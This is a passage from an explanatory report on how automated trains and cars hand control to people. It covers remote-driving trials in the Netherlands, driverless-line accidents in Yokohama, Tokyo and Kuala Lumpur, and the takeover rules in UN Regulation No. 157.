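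Under the principles, an alarm for a fire on the train alerts the controllers and shows them the camera pictures, but need not itself stop the train. A train may enter a station or tunnel with a known fire only if an authorised person has recorded the fire's suspected cause and noted that it poses no risk to the train and that it is safe to continue past the fire or through the smoke. For other emergencies at a station, controllers can make trains stop before reaching it or pass through without stopping.

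Controllers also decide what to do about a safety-critical fault in the train, such as the loss of the voice link in a single carriage. The train can usually still reach the next station safely, but passengers in that carriage could not report an emergency on the way. This arrangement depends on designers having correctly separated the faults that can wait for a controller to read a message from those that cannot, such as one that weakens the brakes.

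### Moving a train that cannot continue normally

A train may be unable to move even when the controller is willing to release it, because the power supply or control system has failed or the train has stalled. The infrastructure manager and the train operator must agree in advance what to do in these cases. One possibility is a "limp home" mode, in which the train continues under its own power with reduced performance. Otherwise, they have to make the train and the track safe for staff, who can then approach and recover or evacuate the train. The voice link between the control centre and the carriages has to keep working for as long as the worst foreseeable incident would last.

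Once the passengers have left, the Office of Rail and Road's principles allow three ways of removing the train:

- An operator boards and drives it from a console with a view of the track.
- An operator drives it remotely from a control room, again with a clear view ahead.
- A rescue train moves it. If the failed train is in front and blocks the view, the rescue driver relies on its cameras or on an assistant at its front end.

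The first two are limited to a preset maximum speed. A low limit makes sense because the equipment that normally checks the track ahead may be what failed, and a person can stop only for what they can see. For this short journey, a train on a line with the highest grade of automation is operated in a way close to driving on sight.

Recovery needs the most care when ATP itself has failed. *Documentation of use cases for Remote Driving* (2023), a design study by the EU rail research partnership Europe's Rail, describes a case in which a remote driver isolates ETCS, removing its protection from the train. The driver can then move the stopped train to a rescue point. The study describes this as an exceptional procedure that severely weakens safety, and requires other rules to make the movement safe before anyone isolates ETCS.

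### The Dutch main-line trials

Main lines are harder to automate than metros because they are often open to their surroundings, have level crossings and carry many kinds of train. Partners in Europe's Rail have therefore been testing whether a person could take over remotely when the automation cannot continue. The Dutch operator NS and the manufacturer CAF equipped a regional passenger train for remote driving and ran it, without passengers, between Hengelo and Enschede. The remote drivers sat in Utrecht, 116 kilometres away.

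The tests progressed from remote driving to remote supervision of automatic driving and then to GoA 4 with remote driving as a fallback. Europe's Rail's *R2DATO WP38 Presentation Young Spoorcongres 2026* (2026) lists 92 test runs and 18 hours for remote driving. The railway needed a derogation for these runs, and two test drivers travelled on the train.

#### Supervising from Utrecht

In the supervision tests, the train accelerated and braked automatically while the remote driver watched and could intervene. The line had no ETCS, so cameras on the train read the lineside signals, and the remote driver had to correct any signal the system misread. In *Results of remotely monitored stabling and bringing a train to the station*, Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026) found that making these corrections was technically possible but usually too slow at high speed.

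The system could interpret a signal reliably only 30 to 40 metres before the train passed it. At 125 km/h, that left the remote driver about 1 second to look at the proposed signal, decide whether it was right, enter the correct colour and number, state whether either was flashing, and confirm the entry. The team suggests better sensors or a speed of 80 to 100 km/h. Slowing down alone would hardly be enough, since a train at 80 km/h covers 40 metres in 1.8 seconds.

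Other interventions worked. The remote drivers could always disengage the automatic driving with a button or the brake lever. Once, a remote driver intervened because the system had not begun to brake for a red signal. The system tends to brake late, so it might still have stopped, but the driver did not want to wait.

If the control connection failed, the train applied its full service brake, the strongest braking used in normal operation. Both remote drivers said this was one reason they felt safe even though some connections were unstable. But there were only two drivers, and both knew the system well. One admitted being more easily distracted than when driving remotely, because there was less to do.

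#### Running at GoA 4

Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026), in *Results of automatically stabling a train*, report 49 automatic runs between June and September 2025, covering about 392 kilometres in 9 hours and 45 minutes. A safety driver on board could take over at any time.

The train's collision avoidance system treated an obstacle much as ATP treats a red signal. If the cameras detected something on the track or within half a metre of it, the system placed a new end of authority in front of the obstacle. The automatic driving system then calculated a braking curve to that point, regardless of why it had been set. If a person was standing between 0.5 and 1.5 metres from the track, the collision avoidance system only reduced the train's speed. If an obstacle came within 15 metres of the train, the collision avoidance system could order full service braking directly.

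Unlike the British principles, this prototype automatically lifts the restriction after an obstacle stop, without requiring an authorised person to record a cause. It first waits for a while after the obstacle has disappeared, so that the train doesn't move off too early. This may be workable at low speed in a shunting yard with a safety driver on board, but an unattended passenger line would have to rely on the sensors to distinguish an obstacle that has gone from one they can no longer detect.

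The sensors' range was the main technical limit. In good visibility, the stereo camera used during the runs consistently detected a person at up to 50 metres and another train at up to 70 metres.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 20 m |
| 34 km/h | 50 m |
| 40 km/h | 68 m |
| 80 km/h | 247 m |

Using their own figures of a 1-second delay and a deceleration of 1.1 m/s², Braakman and colleagues conclude that the system could stop the train in time at speeds of up to 34 km/h. This seems slightly generous, because at that speed the train needs the full 50 metres to stop, which leaves none of the 15-metre gap it is supposed to keep. With the gap included, the same figures give about 28 km/h. Their report gives the top speed of the runs as 125 km/h in some passages and 80 km/h in another. At either speed, the obstacle detection could not have stopped the train in time,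 so the runs depended on the safety driver for protection.

After early integration problems, the team reported no missed obstacles in its tests. It ran them at 20 km/h, in daylight and dry weather, with deliberately placed obstacles and a mannequin in a reflective vest. Most false alarms were cautious ones, such as those triggered by people standing behind the safety line on a platform.

As a fallback, the remote driver in Utrecht could brake the train, switch to remote driving once it was stationary, and continue the journey. The driver could also take over after the train had stopped itself because it no longer met the conditions for automatic operation. For example, a fault in the perception computer or an error in the train's position led to full service braking, and the train could not resume automatic running until the fault or error had cleared.

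These results show that the handover can work technically. They provide little evidence of how well it would work in a real breakdown, because the team deliberately excluded infrastructure failures, train failures and emergencies. Even in favourable conditions, the safety driver sometimes had to get the train moving again manually, for instance when it lost track of its position or could not restart after a station stop.

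Siemens Mobility's head of rail infrastructure, quoted in Global Railway Review, says the German AutomatedTrain project shows that fully automated driving on open railways is feasible. Siemens Mobility developed the technology, however, and feasibility is a lower standard than approval for unattended service.

### Who answers when the train needs help?

The Dutch tests still needed a driver on board partly because the railway's safety radio did not reach the remote desk. A controller warning the train of an emergency would have reached only the cab. *Migration scenarios for Remote Driving* (Funke, Haber and colleagues, 2026) says the local driver can be removed only if calls and emergency alerts always reach a responsible remote operator, who must answer them.

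This includes alerts that a controller sends to all trains near a particular place without knowing which trains they are. The requirement would also apply if one remote driver were responsible for more than one train, though the paper describes that as unlikely. Relaying a call to a distant desk may delay it, so engineers have to measure the delay and the sound quality. Loss of the data link needs a separate safeguard, and the paper proposes that the train then apply its emergency brake automatically.

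Solving the radio problem also matters financially. With one driver at the desk and another on the train, remote driving takes more staff than ordinary driving, and Funke and colleagues conclude that an operator could not run it profitably.

Their detailed radio requirements cover trains that someone is already driving remotely and exclude GoA 4 trains, which have at most a supervisor. The requirements therefore do not specify who would answer a controller's call while the train is still driving itself, or after it has stopped but before a remote driver has taken over.

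Europe's Rail's design study proposes a "lost alarm policy" for alarms that the train itself sends. Each remote centre would decide in advance who receives an alarm when nobody is watching that train. The alarm could go to a supervisor, to a driver with little to do, or to the desks of all drivers who are not controlling a train. With the last option, every driver might leave it to someone else. The study assumes for now that a supervisor remains responsible until passing the task to a driver.

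A remote driver watching several trains may see a danger and press the brake before choosing a train. In the study's provisional solution, all the trains that driver is watching start service braking. The driver then selects the one that needs to stop, and the others continue. The partners could not agree on a rule for emergency braking, because stopping the wrong trains hard could injure passengers.

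In the study's design, taking control of an automated train is easier than handing it back. A remote driver monitoring the train can take control without anyone's consent if no other driver has it. If another driver has control, that driver must agree, and an unanswered request counts as refused. To hand control back to the automation, the driver holds down a button. Before the automation takes over, the train checks that it can drive itself, including whether its obstacle detection is working. If the check fails, the driver stays in control.

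## What do accidents on driverless railways show about the human part?

Accidents in Yokohama, Tokyo and Kuala Lumpur show two kinds of failure. Protection fails when the equipment does not stop a train when it should, and handover fails when a person has to make a decision without the knowledge or the means to make it well. In Yokohama, protection failed, and the train hit a buffer stop before anyone in the control room had a reason to act. In Tokyo, handover failed when controllers restored power to a train without knowing that an earthquake had derailed it. In Kuala Lumpur, one train lost its protection, which led to a handover that also failed.

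### Yokohama: a train that set off backwards

On the evening of 1 June 2019, a five-car train with 25 passengers and no staff stood at Shin-Sugita, a terminus of Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line. The line, a guideway for rubber-tyred trains, has been driverless since 1994. The train was due to head away from the buffer stop at the end of the track, but it ran about 24 metres the other way and hit the buffer at 25 km/h. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) records that 17 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

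Two wires running the length of the train, F and R, carried the signals that set which way the motors turned. *Accident investigation of an automated guideway transit running in reverse* (Ishida and Yamamoto, 2022) describes how the motor control responded to those signals.

| Voltage on F | Voltage on R | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 V | 0 V | Train runs outbound |
| 0 V | 100 V | Train runs inbound |
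| 100 V | 100 V | Train does not run |
| 0 V | 0 V | Train runs in the last direction stored |

The F wire broke on an earlier outbound trip, which had left Shin-Sugita at 19:15. Its insulation, 0.4 millimetres thick, had rubbed against the rough edge of a steel beam until the wire touched the metal and burned through. The break did not affect that trip because the motor control had already stored "outbound". The return trip used the intact R wire, and the motor control stored "inbound".

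When the train was about to leave Shin-Sugita again, the on-board equipment removed the voltage from R and tried to apply it to F. No voltage now reached the motors on either wire, so the motor control stayed set to "inbound" and drove the train towards the buffer.

Losing the direction signal had the same effect as an order to keep the same direction, which is the opposite of a fail-safe design like the Victoria line valve. Ishida and Yamamoto, who both worked for the safety board, consider this stored direction the fundamental cause and say that the design followed that of earlier trains with drivers. A driver would probably have noticed the train moving backwards and braked, so removing the driver also removed a protection that the designers had not listed.

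### Why no protective function stopped the train

Several functions monitored the train's direction, speed or position, but none of them measured whether it was actually moving the right way.

Before departure, the station equipment ordered the train to set its direction to outbound, and the train confirmed that it had. But the confirmation came from the cable that selected the front driving desk, and the fault did not affect that cable. The design originally reported the state of the F and R wires. The operator and the manufacturer changed this during design reviews because of inching, in which a train that has stopped slightly too far along a platform moves back a little. During inching, F and R change over while the selected desk stays the same, so the station equipment would have registered a mismatch. The change avoided this false alarm but also hid a real danger, as a design choice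 by Uber's engineers did in Tempe.

The speed check found nothing wrong either. The signal allowed 40 km/h, and the train never exceeded 25 km/h.

Overrun protection was the last system that could have stopped the train. The final stretch of track before the buffer had its own signal section to stop an arriving train that overshot the platform. An arriving train receives this signal through the antenna at the end nearer the buffer. Because this train was set to outbound, it was using the antenna at its other end, which was 24.6 metres from the boundary of the protected section. The train was about 24.5 metres from the buffer, so the antenna would reach the boundary at about the moment of the collision. The train's recorder first shows the overrun signal when the speed had already fallen to 1.5 km/h.

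The same data suggest that the train hit the buffer under power. Its speed began to drop while the motors were still drawing more than 400 amps and the brakes were off. The emergency brake command appears in the next reading, 0.2 seconds later. The designers had intended the buffer for collisions at up to 10 km/h, with the train also braking. At 25 km/h, a train has more than six times as much kinetic energy as at 10 km/h.

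### What people could have done in Yokohama

The controllers had almost no chance to prevent the collision, because the train moved for about eight seconds and no alarm had warned them of a fault. They learned of the accident when a display showed that the emergency brake had come on and a passenger called to say the train had run backwards. They then checked the platform cameras and stopped all the other trains.

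A driver on board might have prevented it. If the train accelerated steadily at 1 m/s² and could brake at 1.25 m/s², the brakes had to take effect within about 5 seconds after it started moving. Both rates are assumptions, though the acceleration fits the recorded speed and distance. An attentive driver could react in that time, but a controller watching a whole line could hardly do so without an alarm.

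People responded quickly once the train had stopped. The control centre asked for an ambulance at 20:17, and station staff were on board by 20:18. The collision had left the train's doors out of line with the platform gates, so the staff opened a gate that happened to face a door of the first car. Rescuers had brought out all the injured by 20:56. The response was quick partly by luck, because Shin-Sugita was one of only three staffed stations on the line.

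Drivers returned to the line as a temporary measure. As a long-term fix, a council of Japan's transport ministry and seven operators of similar lines decided to change the motor control software, according to Ishida and Yamamoto. The change addresses the stored direction, whereas a driver can react only after the train has started to move.

The Japan Transport Safety Board also investigated why nobody had noticed the danger during the design. It found that the operator, the vehicle manufacturer and the equipment manufacturer had not sufficiently checked that they understood the specifications in the same way, and had not properly identified the hazards beforehand. Better monitoring by controllers would not have corrected these failures. The council was still working on the response when it met in October 2021. Its papers, MLIT's *無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道の事故防止に関する検討会* (2021), include draft guidance on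 how companies should approach the design of driverless systems.

### Tokyo: an emergency stop that depended on a button

That magnitude 5.9 earthquake struck on the evening of 7 October 2021. A train with 29 passengers had just left Toneri-koen station on Tokyo's Nippori-Toneri Liner, a driverless guideway on viaducts. The Japan Transport Safety Board's investigation report, *鉄道事故調査報告書* (2023), reconstructs the next few seconds.

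| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:41:30 | The train leaves the station. |
| 22:41:39 | An earthquake warning sounds in the control room. A controller has felt the shaking and is already holding all trains that are at stations. |
| 22:41:42 | The controller presses the emergency stop button for all moving trains. |
| 22:41:44 | The train's emergency brake takes effect at 49 km/h. |
| 22:41:48 | Wheels that steer the first car through junctions ride up onto the guide rail, which breaks away. |
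| 22:41:50 | The front wheels drop off the running track at about 20 km/h. |
| 22:41:52 | A seismometer detects strong shaking, which triggers an automatic stop and cuts the power. |
| 22:41:53 | The train comes to rest, 169 metres from where it started. |

The line had automatic earthquake protection, but it activated about two seconds after the derailment. The early warning only sounded an alarm, so a person had to stop the trains. The controller followed the manual and took just three seconds to press the button.

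Even that delay may have mattered. The investigators calculated that an automatic system would have sent the stop command 0.75 seconds after the warning, 2.25 seconds sooner. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *東京都交通局 日暮里・舎人ライナー 列車脱線事故* (2023), a set of slides on the investigation, the train would then have stopped about 40 metres earlier and might not have reached the junction where it derailed. It could still have derailed, because it would have been on a viaduct that was rocking at close to the train's natural frequency of about 1 hertz. The operator has since made the stop automatic.

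Eight passengers were injured, none of them reported as seriously hurt. The shaking and the derailment threw most of them against doors, seats or the floor.

### What the controllers knew when they restored the power

The train was now stationary with its power off, and the next steps were up to people. They made the critical decision about twelve minutes later.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 22:48 | A passenger calls to report someone bleeding from the head and asks for the train to move to the next station. A controller says that it will. |
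| 22:53:42 | At the controllers' request, power staff reconnect the section from one substation. The connection fails within a second. |
| 22:53:46 | The system automatically starts to reconnect the section from a second substation. |
| About 22:55 | A controller calls the passenger back to ask about injuries. The passenger mentions sparks. |
| 22:56:00 | The system detects current leaking to earth and disconnects the section. |
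| About 22:57 | Passengers report smoke filling the train. A controller sends two staff from Toneri-koen. |
| About 23:13 | The two staff reach the train and find that it has derailed. |
| About 23:27 | Staff are leading the passengers out, and an ambulance crew has arrived. |

The section was live for a little over two minutes. Sparks flew from beside the derailed train, and smoke came in through open windows. Passengers in the front cars fled to the rear, carrying an injured person with them. One witness remembered a staff member announcing over the intercom that the train would now move, and a passenger replying that this seemed unwise after the sparks. The investigators do not attribute any injuries to the smoke.

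The controllers could see very little of the train. It had no cameras in its cars, and the link that let the control room view the track through the train's camera had apparently failed when the train arrived at Toneri-koen. Station cameras recorded the train rocking violently and bluish-white flashes near it. The control room could view these cameras live, but nothing in the investigators' account suggests that a controller saw this as it happened. Three controllers were on duty, and two who were off duty joined them. They had eleven trains to deal with, five of them between stations.

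Passengers might have told the controllers what the cameras did not show. One said afterwards that even from inside the train, they could see the front car bent away at a strange angle. Another heard the announcement that the power was coming back on and wondered whether the train had derailed. In the recorded conversations, the controllers asked about injuries, but there is no mention of anyone asking whether the train was standing straight. Asking passengers a fixed list of questions would have taken little effort and might have revealed the derailment.

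The failed connection at 22:53 was another clue, because a section that disconnects itself within a second may well be damaged. But the automatic attempt from the second substation began three seconds later, which left nobody time to ask what was wrong. People were meant to decide whether to restore power after an earthquake, yet the equipment was allowed to repeat the attempt by itself. It would be safer to return the decision to people after a failed first attempt.

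### Two instructions that conflicted

The written rules partly explain the controllers' actions. After shaking of "lower 5" or more on Japan's intensity scale, which goes up to 7, the operating rules required all trains to stop until staff had inspected the line, including by walking the whole track. Because this would take more than ten minutes, the emergency manual required controllers to start evacuating passengers immediately, but it contained no instructions for doing so.

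The controllers decided to restore power section by section and move each train to the next station at no more than 5 km/h, watching the available cameras and ready to stop it. This was quicker than walking passengers along a viaduct at night, and it worked for other trains on the line, but it meant applying power to the derailed train before anyone had checked the train or the track.

The Japan Transport Safety Board recommended that after such an earthquake the operator should not restore power until it has confirmed the condition of all trains and facilities. It also wanted the evacuation procedure written into the manual and considered cameras inside the trains desirable. In *Derailment Accident of an Automated Guideway Transit due to Great Earthquake*, Ishida and Ogawa (2024) also stress that evacuation procedures must be settled in advance when a train has no crew. In May 2025 the operator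 submitted its plan for carrying out the recommendations, and the Board states in *東京都交通局日暮里・舎人ライナー列車脱線事故に係る勧告に基づき講ずべき措置について（実施計画）* (2025) that the plan reflects them.

The recommended order is safer for a damaged train, but it makes injured passengers on every other train wait longer. The added wait depends on how quickly someone can reach each train. In Tokyo, the two staff took about 16 minutes to reach a train that had stopped less than 200 metres from their station.

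A crew member on board can save much of that time. The Japan Transport Safety Board describes another accident on a rubber-tyred line, in which a driver was on board with about 100 passengers. After the train stopped, the driver walked through it and found that the front of the sixth car had tilted and shifted about 50 centimetres to the left. Staff who arrived later found that a damaged tyre had left the running track. The driver had not identified the fault but had seen enough to know that the train should not move. Cameras in the cars could provide some of the same information if their link survives the accident.

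### Kuala Lumpur: driving by hand without protection

On 24 May 2021, both on-board computers of an empty driverless train in Kuala Lumpur failed, one after the other. A member of staff took over and drove the train by hand in the wrong direction. Meanwhile, the control centre let a train with 213 passengers depart. The two trains collided in a tunnel, and more than 200 people were injured.

On a line of this type, the on-board computers also run the train's part of ATP and report its position to the signalling. If both computers fail, a person can still drive the train, but nothing on board will stop them from going too far or the wrong way. The other train's ATP may have been fully working, but it could not have helped much, because ATP keeps two trains apart only if the signalling has the correct position for both.

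Staff then have to replace the lost protection with a procedure. The person driving must confirm the direction before moving and keep reporting the train's position. Controllers must hold every other train that could meet it until they are certain where the driven train is. Each check can catch a mistake in the other, provided the controllers do not assume that the driver is following the plan.

Trains ran in the wrong direction in both Yokohama and Kuala Lumpur, but for different reasons. In Yokohama, the equipment sent the train the wrong way, and a driver might have corrected the error. In Kuala Lumpur, a person chose the wrong direction after the equipment that might have corrected the error had failed. Putting a driver back on a train therefore adds protection if ATP is still working, but can be dangerous if the driver is there because ATP has failed.

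### How often do such accidents happen?

These three accidents were chosen because something went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often handovers fail. They leave out the times a controller released a stopped train without incident, whether after a proper check or with no check at all. Even on the night of the Tokyo earthquake, the trains that controllers moved successfully would have attracted little attention if another had not derailed.

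Official investigations are selective too. The Japan Transport Safety Board investigates practically every derailment and every collision between trains, according to the rules in its *Annual Report 2024* (2024). It generally investigates an accident that injures passengers but kills no one only if the accident is exceptional in some other way. The Yokohama accident qualified because a driverless train had run in the wrong direction. If a train stopped abruptly and bruised several passengers, the accident might never appear in the board's reports.

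A small number of accidents leaves the accident rate very uncertain, even when all the accidents and the total distance the trains covered are known. If a line has had one accident in a given period, and accidents occur independently at a constant rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. The upper figure is around 220 times the lower one.

A fair comparison with staffed railways would also have to use lines that have platform gates and tracks separated from road traffic, as both Japanese lines do. These features prevent many accidents whether or not a train has a driver.

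## How does an automated car hand control to the person inside?

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake within a lane for long periods without further driver input. It sets times and limits for the transition demand in a Level 3 car, for the minimum risk manoeuvre (MRM) that follows if nobody responds, and for emergency braking.

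These systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic, mostly motorways. The regulation took effect in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h, which rose to 130 km/h in January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a history of the amendments. Above 60 km/h, the car must be able to change lanes during an MRM, for example to reach the hard shoulder. The regulation has been amended since, but the summary of Supplement 4 in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) covers lane changes and the system's status after a restart, and lists no change to the timings.

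### From the demand to the stop

Some transition demands are for planned events, which are known in advance, such as reaching the exit where the route leaves the motorway. The car must issue these demands early enough that, if nobody responds, an MRM can bring it to a stop before it reaches that point. Other demands are for unplanned events, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling off a truck. The car must issue these as soon as it detects the problem. It must also issue a demand immediately if a fault prevents it from meeting the regulation's requirements.

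The fallback user can also trigger a demand by unfastening the seat belt, leaving the seat for more than a second, using the indicator, or pressing the brake or accelerator firmly enough.

If the fallback user does not respond, the sequence is as follows.

| Time since the demand began | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Gives a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration, and shuts off films and other distractions on its own displays |
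| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include something the person can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts the MRM and switches on the hazard lights |
| During the MRM | Slows down, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s² |
| At standstill | Switches the automated system off and stays put until a person moves the car manually |

Until the MRM starts, the system continues to drive. It may slow down, but it should not normally stop unless something is in the way. The automation keeps the driving task until the person has taken it, because if it switched itself off when the takeover demand began, the car would have no driver while the person reacted.

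The MRM may start after ten seconds at the earliest, but a maker may allow longer. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, the car may instead start the MRM immediately. It may also brake harder than 4 m/s², either after such a failure or very briefly as a jolt to get the person's attention.

### How far the car travels in ten seconds

In ten seconds at constant speed, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. If it then brakes from speed *v* at *a* = 4 m/s², it travels another *v*²/2*a* before stopping.

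| Speed | First 4 s | First 10 s | Braking at 4 m/s² | Total from demand to standstill | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 67 m | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14 s |
| 130 km/h | 144 m | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19 s |

A car travelling at 130 km/h must issue the takeover demand more than half a kilometre before a planned event. If it braked more gently, at 2 m/s², that distance would increase to 687 metres.

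An unplanned event may be so close that the car would reach it before the ten seconds are over. At 130 km/h, for example, a car whose sensors detect a blocked lane 200 metres ahead would reach the obstruction in 5.5 seconds. The regulation therefore requires the car to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle or a blockage, at any speed at which the system operates. In this example, that takes a deceleration of about 3.3 m/s², which is still fairly ordinary braking. The car can issue a demand at the same time, but avoiding the collision does not depend on anybody answering it.

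Fog is harder because the car cannot stop short of it. If visibility suddenly falls below what the system needs, the car still has to drive in those conditions for at least ten seconds. Slowing down helps because the car covers less distance in that time and its sensors don't need to reach as far.

### Emergency braking during a handover

The regulation has a separate emergency manoeuvre for an imminent collision, which it defines as one that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². Assuming no equipment delays, a collision with a stationary obstacle becomes imminent at about 130 metres when the car is travelling at 130 km/h, and at about 28 metres when it is travelling at 60 km/h. Without braking, the car would hit the obstacle in 3.6 seconds at the higher speed and 1.7 seconds at the lower speed.

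In such a case the car must brake, as hard as it can if necessary. It may also swerve, but it may cross a lane marking only if its sensors cover the surroundings well enough and crossing is at least as safe as braking. The car does not wait for an answer to a transition demand before braking or swerving. By contrast, Uber's test car in Tempe suppressed hard braking for a second to give the operator a chance to act.

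The emergency manoeuvre and the MRM also end differently. After an emergency stop, the system stays on and the car may drive off again by itself. After an MRM, the car may not do so, and the person must restart the engine or power system before using the automation again. This difference is reasonable because a car that braked for somebody cutting in can continue once the road is clear, whereas an MRM means that the automation could not continue or that the person did not respond when needed.

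### Checking that someone is available

A person who is asleep or has climbed into the back may not respond to a demand to take over, so the regulation requires the car to monitor whether the fallback user is in the seat, belted and able to drive. To count as available, the person must have met at least two criteria in the last 30 seconds. Possible criteria include blinking, eye closure, a deliberate movement of the head or body, and the use of a control that only the driver can reach. Otherwise the car must give a warning and issue a transition demand no later than 15 seconds after the warning starts.

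If somebody falls asleep immediately after meeting both criteria, the car may treat them as available for another 30 seconds, warn them for 15 seconds and then wait at least 10 seconds before it starts the MRM. In those 55 seconds, a car at 130 km/h covers about 2 kilometres. The automation is driving throughout, so the delay is not dangerous in itself. But if roadworks appear during that time, the car will send its takeover request to someone who is asleep.

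Drowsiness is harder to detect than sleep. A drowsy person still blinks and moves, and could meet both criteria while unfit to drive. Under the regulation, the manufacturer chooses the criteria and must justify them with evidence, so how well a car recognises drowsiness depends a good deal on its design.

### How long people take

Takeover time usually means the time from the car's demand until the person starts to steer or brake. In 2019, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 129 studies of takeover time. People took over faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they held a device or were doing a visual task. These findings remain useful, although many of the experiments predate the first Level 3 cars on general sale.

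A more recent review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), gives an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across studies. At 130 km/h, a car travels 98 metres in that time. But the means of the individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In the slowest study, a car at that speed that started its MRM at ten seconds and braked at 4 m/s² would have stopped before the average participant took over. People probably take that long only when they have no reason to hurry. Still, with such a wide spread, an average is a poor basis for a time limit, which has to suit slow people as well. Even a single study's mean doesn't show how long its slowest participants took.

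The review also cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with means between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds and a calculated overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average across studies. The people in these cars were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road. If so, their times are a poor guide to how quickly somebody who has been reading for half an hour would take over. According to the review, takeover times in real cars can also differ substantially from those in driving simulators, where researchers do much of this work.

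In a Delft University of Technology experiment reported in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), participants sat in a simulator that did not move while the automation drove along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h. Meanwhile, they did an n-back task, which occupies a person's memory by having them compare each new item with one that came a set number of steps earlier. Researchers can make the task harder or easier. The demand to take over came when the car was 7 seconds, or about 194 metres, from a collision site ahead. Each participant went through nine takeovers, one for each combination of three traffic densities and three versions of the task.

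Each participant experiences every combination of traffic and mental load, so the design can separate the two effects from each other and from differences between people. But each demand to take over came only 30 to 60 seconds after the automation had started, which is too short for anyone to become bored or drowsy, and by the ninth demand nobody can have been very surprised. The results of such a design therefore apply best to people who are busy but awake and expect to have to take over.

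The 7 seconds also differ from the regulation's sequence. A compliant car would have to brake for the obstacle itself if the person did nothing, and normally could not start an MRM for another 3 seconds. The experiment tests how people perform when they alone must avoid a collision, a situation the regulation is meant to prevent.

### Why hands on the wheel are not enough

A fast response to a takeover demand doesn't show that a person is ready to drive, because people can grab the wheel almost by reflex, before they know what is happening. For example, a fallback user who is answering an email when the car demands a takeover for roadworks ahead might grab the wheel within a second, see the cones, steer left and hit a car that has been beside them for the last half minute.

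*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes the time a driver needs to return their hands to the wheel from the takeover time, which involves more thought. Drivers who were more aware of their surroundings returned their hands sooner, but the link between awareness and takeover time is less clear. The paper cites 2024 work by Jia, Huang and Du in which greater awareness did not always go with a shorter takeover time, especially in complex situations. According to the paper, studies that report a clear benefit from awareness often do not distinguish the two times.

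Researchers judge the quality of a takeover by how sharply the driver then brakes and steers, how far the car strays from its path, and the minimum time to collision, the shortest time in which the car would have hit something had it kept its speed and course. Agrawal and Peeta found in 2021 that drivers' awareness before the takeover had no significant effect on its quality, while mental stress made it worse. In 2024, Liu and colleagues identified cognitive load as a critical predictor of safety. *Multidimensional Assessment* concludes that spare mental capacity and load matter more than awareness alone.

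Awareness still matters, because the driver in the roadworks example crashed for lack of it. A person may also know that a car is beside them but be too overloaded to act on it in time. And a driver who brakes hard for a good reason scores badly on a measure of smoothness, so the measures may understate the benefit of awareness.

Under the UN regulation, when somebody takes hold of the wheel in response to a demand, the system may switch off only if it also confirms that they are attentive. It may treat them as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, if they are looking at the mirrors, or if their head movements are directed mainly towards driving. This rules out a person who holds the wheel while still reading, but it cannot show what somebody looking at the road has understood. The car could check further by keeping control a little longer and testing whether the person's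 steering fits the situation, but both would then be acting on the controls for longer.

### Taking over when the car is already stopping

A fallback user who misses the ten seconds can still take over during the MRM. A car that brakes from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² slows to about 87 km/h in 3 seconds. Its hazard lights are on by then, and traffic behind may be approaching 43 km/h faster. The car may also be about to change lanes, which the regulation generally allows from 3 seconds into the MRM. Someone who looks up at this point has to work out why the car is slowing and where it is going, as well as what caused the demand.

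What happens next depends on what the person does.

| Action during the MRM | Effect under the regulation |
|---|---|
| Takes hold of the wheel without looking up | The MRM continues |
| Takes hold of the wheel and the car confirms that they are attentive | The system switches off and the person is driving |
| Steers with more than a set force and duration | The system switches off, unless it suppresses the input |
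| Brakes harder than the car, with hands on the wheel | The system switches off and the person is driving |
| Brakes harder than the car, without holding the wheel | The person's braking takes effect, but the system continues to steer |

The last case is useful because a startled person may well stamp on the brake before taking the wheel, and if braking alone switched the system off, nobody would be steering.

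A sharp pull on the wheel is more problematic. The regulation lets the maker vary the necessary force according to whether the person seems attentive, so a car can require a firmer pull from somebody who is looking down. But an alarmed person is likely to pull firmly, and may gain control without having shown that they understand the situation. Requiring confirmed attention in every case would also cause problems, because a camera that failed to recognise a person's eyes behind sunglasses could lock an attentive driver out of the controls. As a compromise, the car may reduce or suppress an input that it detects would cause an imminent collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may also delay switching off automated driving until the danger has passed.

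When the system switches off, it must not hand the car to another function that continuously steers or controls speed, because the person might believe the car was still driving itself. Functions that intervene only in an emergency, such as automatic emergency braking, must stay on. The car may reduce its steering support gradually to help the person get used to steering again.

(A later section deals with the danger to a car that has stopped in a live lane and with getting it moving again.)

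### The newer UN regulation

The rules for fully automated driving that the UN forum approved in June 2026 also cover cars that hand over to a fallback user. They will exist as both UN Regulation No. 185, under which countries recognise each other's approvals, and a global technical regulation that countries such as the United States can write into their own law. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the proposal for Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles. That makes it far broader than Regulation No. 157.

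The new rules also rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests, as the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted them explained in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). Makers must instead present a safety case, which is a reasoned argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. They also need a safety management system and must monitor and report how their vehicles perform in service.

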